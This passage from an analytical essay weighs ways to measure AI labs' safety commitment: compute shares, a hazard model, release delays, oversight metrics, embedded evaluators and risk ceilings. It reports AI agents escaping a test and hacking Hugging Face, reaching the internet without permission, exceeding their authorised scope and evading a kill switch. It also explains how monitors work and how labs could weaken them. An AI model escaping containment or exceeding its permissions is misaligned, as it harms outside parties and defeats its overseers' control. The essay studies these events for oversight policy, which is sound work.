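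The AI Futures Project considers one alternative to be competitive with publication. Auditors would confirm that a lab was using the compute for safety research, estimate how much its own models would gain from any capability insights, and adjust the floor to account for that gain. Researchers could then work on the latest models in private, but auditors would have to make the estimates that the publication rule is meant to avoid.

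### Who gives up the compute

A lab that raises safety's share has to take the compute from something else. Gan's economic model compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, and measures each option by how much service customers lose. Gan assumes that capability research starts with 50% of the compute, safety with 5% and customers with 45%. The model follows one lab for 18 months, from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost any cognitive task.

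The monthly hazard is the risk that people permanently lose control of AI in a given month, if they haven't already. It equals

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, h(F) is the risk from a month of running a model that capable, and k(F) is the risk that comes with each further gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later risk.

Safety knowledge grows each month in proportion to

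½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

where s is safety's share of compute. At 5% the formula gives 1. At 15% it gives about 1.37, so three times the share produces only 37% more knowledge a month. This is because Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns.

In the main version, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months. If the lab uses fixed shares of compute throughout and doesn't change capability research's share, it can stay within this limit while raising safety's share to about 15% and cutting customers' share to about 35%. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of the value because Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of compute.

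The lab could instead take the compute from capability research. The speed of that research is also proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share from 50% to 25% cuts the speed to 71%. The lab finishes in month 22 instead of month 18, and the delay would be longer if its total compute weren't growing. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people to each level of capability for longer.

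Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the capability team's chips after the 18 months. If all of them can serve customers immediately, any delay means losing a lot of service. Taking slightly more compute from customers then removes 0.084 units of total hazard per unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If none of those chips can serve customers, capability research is the better source, at 0.111. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

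A different starting split of compute can reverse the answer. If capability research began with more than 64% of the compute, taking compute for safety from it would be the smaller loss, even if customers could use every chip it released. Gan applies this to Anthropic's accounts and concludes that the compute should come from capability research. That holds only if most of the 73% not spent on serving paying customers went to capability research, and some of it may have gone to free users or safety.

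Taking a chip from customers also loses more value as the lab takes more of them, because each remaining chip is worth more. If customers can lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, taking chips from capability research loses less value, whatever happens to its chips afterwards. The better source for a modest increase in safety compute may therefore be the wrong choice for a large one.

### What the risk figures depend on

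In Gan's model, funding safety from customers and doing more of it early lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but this result depends on assumed risks. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, where it appears "for the sake of example". When Gan starts from 25% instead, the same policy lowers the risk to 14%.

Both results amount to roughly halving the total hazard, H, which is related to the probability of catastrophe, P, by

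P = 1 − e^(−H)

Probabilities of 75% and 51% correspond to hazards of 1.39 and 0.71, and probabilities of 25% and 14% to hazards of 0.29 and 0.15. The second hazard in each pair is about half the first, so how much safety compute helps depends mostly on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. Gan chose that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave 40% as an example of the risk if outside assessors limited how much danger each company could create, but Gan treats it as the result of a pause. If a pause would help less than that, the model overstates what a higher safety share would achieve.

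Gan's advice about timing, which is to give safety more compute relative to customers at the start, depends less on the exact risks. Knowledge gained early protects people through more of the dangerous period, and customers lose less by giving up compute early than they would later, when models are better. A pledge that sets only a total over several years, as OpenAI's appeared to, lets a lab do most of the work at the end, when it would help less. The advice would be weaker if safety research became much more productive once better models were available to study.

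### How spillovers change the cost of a fixed share

A regulator may have to set safety's share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan finds that a constant share is a fairly safe choice in that situation. This no longer holds if safety work also advances capability, because better models then arrive sooner and customers lose less from the same safety share. But safety researchers also have less time before each new level of capability.

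The size of this effect depends on how much capability research the lab still does. The AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of compute to safety would advance capability as much as another 5% used directly for capability research, a spillover of one-fifth. At that rate, a lab with 50% of its compute in capability research and 15% in safety would in effect have 53% in capability research. Under Gan's square-root rule, its capability research would go about 3% faster.

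Under the AI Futures Project's proposed minimums, the lab would have only 5% in capability research. The same rate of spillover would double that to an effective 10%, making its research about 41% faster. So the line between safety and capability matters most under the strictest limits, because the safety budget can then become a large source of capability progress.

Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and can enforce the split. Suppose the lab reports 50% for capability and 15% for safety, but a third of the safety compute goes to capability research. The true shares are then 55% and 10%. By Gan's formulas, the lab gains safety knowledge 21% faster than it did when safety's share was 5%, instead of 37% faster, and its capability research speeds up by about 5% when it should have stayed the same.

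## Measures that could replace the share

A lab can relabel a chip-hour in its records more easily than it can disguise a decision to withhold a finished model. Outsiders could therefore measure what the lab gives up for safety, how well it supervises its models, or how much danger it creates, instead of how it divides its budget. These measures can be judged by the same tests as the share, which are whether anyone can separate safety from ordinary business, whether an outsider can check the figure, whether the company can game it, and whether it rises and falls with the risk.

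### Delays and withheld models

OpenAI held back a good deal of work in 2026. In July a swarm of its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI announced another pause in late September, after agents had again reached the public internet without permission. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, reports that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

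OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer if those improvements aren't good enough by January, though its smaller research projects have continued.

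A company that delays a release for safety can give up far more than its safety budget would suggest. Dario Amodei made this argument in a reply to a critic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and made the models generally available. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

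A delay can also have commercial or technical causes. A company may be short of chips, or its new model may not be good enough. Even the stated reasons are often partly commercial. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable assets, so it would want to protect them from theft even if it cared nothing about safety. Few businesses would buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as a faulty product. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices were costly but thinks other considerations compelled them in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

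Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The best outside evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk makes it likely that Anthropic postponed something, but not that safety was the main reason. The share price rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

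A company could also game the measure by announcing an unrealistic date and then "delaying" to the date it had always expected. It could avoid suspicion of this by giving an auditor its training schedule and its conditions for going ahead in advance.

The larger problem is that pauses often follow accidents. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped, but a lab that had no such escape might have no reason to pause. Counting weeks of delay would make the second lab look less committed to safety. A pause can also have less effect than its length suggests. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, use of other models offset most of the fall in chip use.

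### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, to give human researchers time to study the model. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. The AI Futures Project's best guess for a legal minimum is nine months, about 20 times as long.

How much research Anthropic loses depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, because researchers can keep using the old one. If the new model would make capability research 20% faster, the lab loses about 2.8 days' worth of research at the old speed over 14 days. If it would double the speed, the lab loses 14 days' worth. The lab therefore loses the most research under the rule when a new model would speed up research most, which is probably also when more time to study it would be most useful.

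But Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt as safety research and hasn't committed to publishing a log of which jobs used the model. Confirming that Anthropic had kept to the wait would be hard for the same reason that a spending share is unreliable.

### Staff and chips moved to safety

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. Most of the first group came from teams that train or run models. Glass.ai counted 119 full-time safety staff at Anthropic earlier in the year, though that count is disputed, and the move could nearly double that number.

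Mark Chen of OpenAI said the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips, that would be 5,000 to 10,000 chips. But if he meant 5% to 10% of the chips used for training, and training used half of the total, it would be 2,500 to 5,000.

A transfer is easier to interpret than a share, because it compares a company with itself. If Anthropic's definition of safety is too generous, it was probably too generous before the transfer as well. A transfer from frontier teams also takes resources away from capability research, while hiring 100 extra safety researchers doesn't. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, similarly defines "pacing" AI as companies moving talent and compute from the riskiest work to safety research or to applications of existing models if automated research crosses a danger threshold.

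However, staff who move to safety may still do work that also serves commercial purposes. Those who protect the model weights also protect trade secrets, and those who improve alignment may improve the product. The company can also move staff back without telling anyone, so an outsider would need figures for several dates. Payroll records would help an auditor confirm that people had changed teams, but not that their work had changed.

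### Paying for what the market would not

An incremental cost measure would count only spending that the company would not have made for commercial reasons. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are a good candidate for inclusion. Amodei told his critic that they block enough harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive.

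Suppose such a filter costs $20m a year to run and loses the company $50m in profit because it frustrates researchers, but saves an expected $30m in lawsuits and reputational damage. The incremental cost is $20m + $50m − $30m = $40m, but a spending share would count only the $20m.

The company's managers know most about these amounts, but they would get more credit by exaggerating the lost sales and playing down the lawsuits. An auditor could look for forecasts that staff wrote before the decision, when they had less reason to impress outsiders. The auditor could also check whether similar companies sell models without the filter. If they do, the company probably doesn't need it to compete.

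That comparison stops working if the rivals copy the filter. Amodei wants them to copy Anthropic's practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". If they all did, an auditor looking at the market would conclude that every company needed the filter for commercial reasons, and would give Anthropic no credit for starting the trend.

The AI Futures Project has proposed that auditors estimate how much a lab's models gain from its safety research. That would cover part of the commercial benefit, but auditors would also have to estimate the value of avoided lawsuits and customers' trust. Two competent auditors' estimates could easily differ by more than the cost of running the filter.

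The incremental cost can also fall when the danger rises, because a safety measure may then save the company more in legal costs. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. If the filter's expected legal savings rose from $30m to $70m, its incremental cost would drop to zero, although it would protect people just as well. So a high incremental cost is decent evidence that a company made a sacrifice, but a low one may only mean that the law has made safety profitable.

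### How well oversight works

Measures of oversight avoid the problem of motive, because a monitor that catches a dangerous action is useful whoever benefits from it. A lab could report three figures for its agents.

- **Coverage** is the share of their actions that a monitor examines.
- **Latency** is the time between a harmful action and its discovery.
- **Escalation** is the share of actions that the monitor passes to a person.

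Chan and colleagues propose measures of this general kind to find out whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up as AI does more of that research.

Suppose a lab's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous. A monitor examines 95% of all actions and recognises 80% of the dangerous ones it examines. People then act in time on 90% of those. The system stops 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68%, of the dangerous actions, so about 32 a day succeed. Examining every action would cut that to about 28, while keeping coverage at 95% and raising the recognition rate to 95% would cut it to about 19.

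Coverage is the easiest figure to publish, but in this case the recognition rate matters more. The lab can't calculate that rate from its alerts, because it doesn't know what the monitor missed. It could estimate the rate by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor finds, though real dangerous actions may be better hidden.

Escalation is harder to interpret. If the monitor also flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions it examines, people get about 950 false alarms a day along with 76 real ones. Fewer escalations could mean that the agents behave better, that the monitor has become more accurate, or that the lab has made it less sensitive to save its staff time.

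Mark Chen said OpenAI now monitors all training runs as well as deployed models, which suggests high coverage. But the monitors may have less written reasoning to check than before. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models' design so they can think for longer before writing each piece of their reasoning. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may also make their reasoning harder for people to follow. The recognition rate could therefore fall even if coverage stayed at 100%.

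Victims can sometimes check latency. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. That period includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to report it, which the company could improve separately. Outsiders learn about latency this way only after a serious failure, and only if the victim makes it public.

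Oversight figures track risk better than spending does, but they don't cover every risk. A monitor that stops rogue agents doesn't prevent a customer from using a model's advice to make a weapon. The same delay in stopping a rogue agent also becomes more dangerous as models improve, because the agent can do more damage in an hour.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider can't confirm most of these figures without access to the lab's records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company.

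CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators get less access. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

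Excluding model design is awkward because, if Anthropic made a change like the one at OpenAI, METR might see that a monitor had become less reliable but be unable to find out why. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that letting evaluators in is useful, but that labs haven't given them the full access they promised.

Six people also can't examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services, but the staffing of a separate METR study supports his point. That study addressed a fairly narrow question, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. ItMETR used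 the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in the published study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and describe what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed. Readers therefore know where they have to trust METR without seeing the evidence.

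Independence is also a concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR took no payment for the study, only free use of Anthropic's models. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators or guaranteeing their access for several years.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, and redacted some of what METR could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Around the same time, it fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the only reason he was given was how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that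 it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but other employees may well be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project treats spending, speed and capability as proxies for what a regulator wants to limit. Its preferred rule would cap existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control) at perhaps 1% per company per month. The government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access. Each would estimate the risk from a company's plans for a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company could go ahead.

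This ceiling still allows a high total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The AI Futures Project chose the 1% figure because it expects development at full speed to be even more dangerous, and doubts that American rules alone could reduce the risk much further while China continued development.

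The main advantage is that nobody would have to classify spending. A company would get credit for anything that made its work less dangerous, such as using a less efficient design that people can understand or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, but not for an expensive safety project that didn't work. It could also move faster when it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

All of this depends on the assessors' judgement. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.2%, so the company has to stop. If the first two get 40% of the weight each and the third gets 20%, the average is 0.9% and the company can continue.

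Experience can't settle such disagreements quickly. If the true risk of catastrophe is 1% a month, the chance of a year without one is 89%. If the risk is 5% a month, the chance is still 54%. A year without catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, and a catastrophe would settle the disagreement too late.

Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened is much harder than the questions assessors already disagree about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' work, and thought a threshold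 for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. METR could estimate the speed of progress from test scores, but even that estimate had a wide range. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate.

Companies would have a strong incentive to press assessors for lower figures, and the AI Futures Project admits that an institution that could resist this pressure would be difficult to build. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with one compute limit for everyone. A monthly ceiling might discourage research that takes years to reduce risk.

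### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation shows that a limit on risk can work. The AI Futures Project cites a US limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. A 1% monthly risk from AI, spread evenly over the month, is nearly 14,000 times that limit per hour, and the harm would be far worse than a plane crash.

Aircraft engineers can estimate such small probabilities partly because they can test components separately. If two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a single fault that disables both occurs once in a million hours, the failure rate is 1,000 times the limit. AI researchers don't have reliable failure rates for most safeguards, and they can't assume that two safeguards are independent when similar models run both.

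Regulators can also check the estimates against experience. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and met the limit exactly would have one such failure about every 20 years, so several in one year would show that the estimate was wrong. An AI regulator could collect similar evidence on smaller failures, such as agents that escape from tests, but would still have to guess how often a small failure becomes a catastrophe.

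Nuclear power illustrates the problem with going back to a spending share. ptd proposed a 25% pledge based on an estimate that safety makes up 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, but that estimate doesn't establish that any plant is safe. Suppose a plant costs $10bn, including $2.5bn for safety. If construction delays add $2.5bn to the other costs, safety's share falls from 25% to 20%, though the reactor is no more dangerous. Another plant could spend 25% on safety and still put its backup generators where a flood would reach them.

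David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants labs to learn from both industries. According to Tom's Hardware, he argues that labs have far less redundancy and rigour than either, even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than a meltdown. The article also mentions a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue OpenAI agent. An inspector could ask whether the lab had a second way to stop the agent and whether anyone had tested it. The answers would be useful even if the inspector didn't know what either switch cost.

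| Measure | Separate from ordinary business? | Can an outsider check it? | How could a company game it? | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays, withheld models and transfers to safety | Partly, since they can have commercial or technical causes | Release dates, yes; internal plans and transfers, only with access | Announce a false schedule or move staff back later | Weakly, since pauses often follow accidents |
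| Incremental cost | Yes in principle, but only by estimating what the company would have done anyway | Only with access to internal forecasts, and auditors may disagree | Exaggerate lost sales and play down commercial benefits | Weakly, since it measures sacrifice |
| Oversight in operation | No need to separate them | Yes, if evaluators have enough staff, access and freedom to publish | Make monitors less sensitive or restrict evaluators | Fairly well for failures that monitors can detect |
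| Ceiling on estimated risk | No need to separate them | Outsiders can examine the reasoning, but can't confirm the probability | Put pressure on assessors or withhold evidence | Directly, if the assessors are right |
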